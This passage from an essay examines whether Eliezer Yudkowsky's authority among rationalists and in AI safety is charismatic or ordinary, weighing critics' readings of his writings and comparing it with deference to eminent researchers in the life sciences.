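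In defence, Davis argued that an outsider can read the text as well as observe the people who revere it, and can check whether it appeals to experiments and reasoning or to divine revelation. Taylor found some of both styles in the text. She mentioned passages on "the virtue of the Void" that a textbook would not contain, but said that Yudkowsky was trying to make the mathematics personal and engaging. She also compared rationalists with Mormons, who likewise have unusual beliefs about the future and about space. But she thought rationalists differed in claiming that they can defend their beliefs from premises any scientist would accept, which exposes them to refutation.

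Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, give a less friendly account in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares write something closer to theology than to science, because the pair develop long theories about ultrapowerful beings that do not exist, support them with parables, and claim that we face a choice between salvation and extinction, which no present observation could refute. The three founders have a commercial interest in the question, though that doesn't make them wrong. Their criticism is about how Yudkowsky reasons, so it could be true even if all his readers examined his reasoning critically.

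The replies to the essay on the EA Forum show two ways of using a canon. One member answered that in the Sequences Yudkowsky had "unsurprisingly" anticipated the demand for empirical evidence, and gave a link. Another argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are very capable, so its absence today shows little, and that a chain of logic can still give grounds for concern. The first member treated the text as settling the matter, while anyone can judge the second member's argument without knowing where it came from.

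Collier used the canon in a third way, against its author. She traced the book's biggest weakness to a failure to change one's mind in response to evidence, a fault that "a young blogger named Eliezer Yudkowsky" had described years earlier. She pointed out that in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed programmers would write AI by hand and concluded that it would have alien values. In 2025 he and Soares wrote that engineers grow AI by training it, and gave this as a reason for the same conclusion. She advised newcomers who want his real argument to read his old posts instead of the book.

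Davis similarly holds Yudkowsky to his own writings. He thinks that if someone writes one thing in 2009 and something incompatible in 2016, others should be able to ask why and should get an answer. He complained that many people, including Yudkowsky, now regard this expectation as naive. Taylor offered a counterexample. When somebody pointed out that AI had not quickly passed the range of intelligence between village idiot and Einstein, Yudkowsky replied that he had simply been wrong.

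Weber's charismatic leader replaces what is written with his own word. Collier and Davis instead hold Yudkowsky to his earlier writing, even against what he says now. They may be following a tradition that now binds its founder, as custom binds a chief, or they may accept his old standards because the standards are good. The same doubt applies to anyone who refuses to defer because Yudkowsky taught her not to. She may have taken the rule from him on trust, but if she applies it to him and can explain why it is a good rule, it no longer matters much where she learned it. Collier and Davis meet both conditions, but the forum member with the link does not, and nobody knows which case is more typical.

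### The comparison with ordinary science

Several of these signs of charisma also occur in fields that nobody would call cults. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied areas of the life sciences after an eminent researcher died early. The researcher's collaborators published less in the area. People who had never worked with the researcher published markedly more and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a living leader.

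An eminent biologist's presence shapes what others pursue, even though biologists can run experiments and their journals use anonymous reviewers. Some influence beyond the arguments is therefore normal, even in a field that relies largely on argument. Yudkowsky's influence would support the charismatic reading only if it were greater than a leading biologist's or of a different kind. If people commonly believed the remark that humanity had no chance without him, that would count as evidence for the charismatic reading, but the extra attention readers give his posts probably would not.

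In one respect, AI safety looks less dependent on its founder than the areas that Azoulay and his colleagues studied. Rivals such as Christiano and Cotra brought in different methods and assumptions, and people came to defer to them, while Yudkowsky was still publishing. But mistakes in biology tend to come to light sooner than mistakes in AI safety, because someone can repeat the experiment. Where nobody can do that, a founder's influence may outlast the reasons for it, whether he gained it by argument or by charisma.
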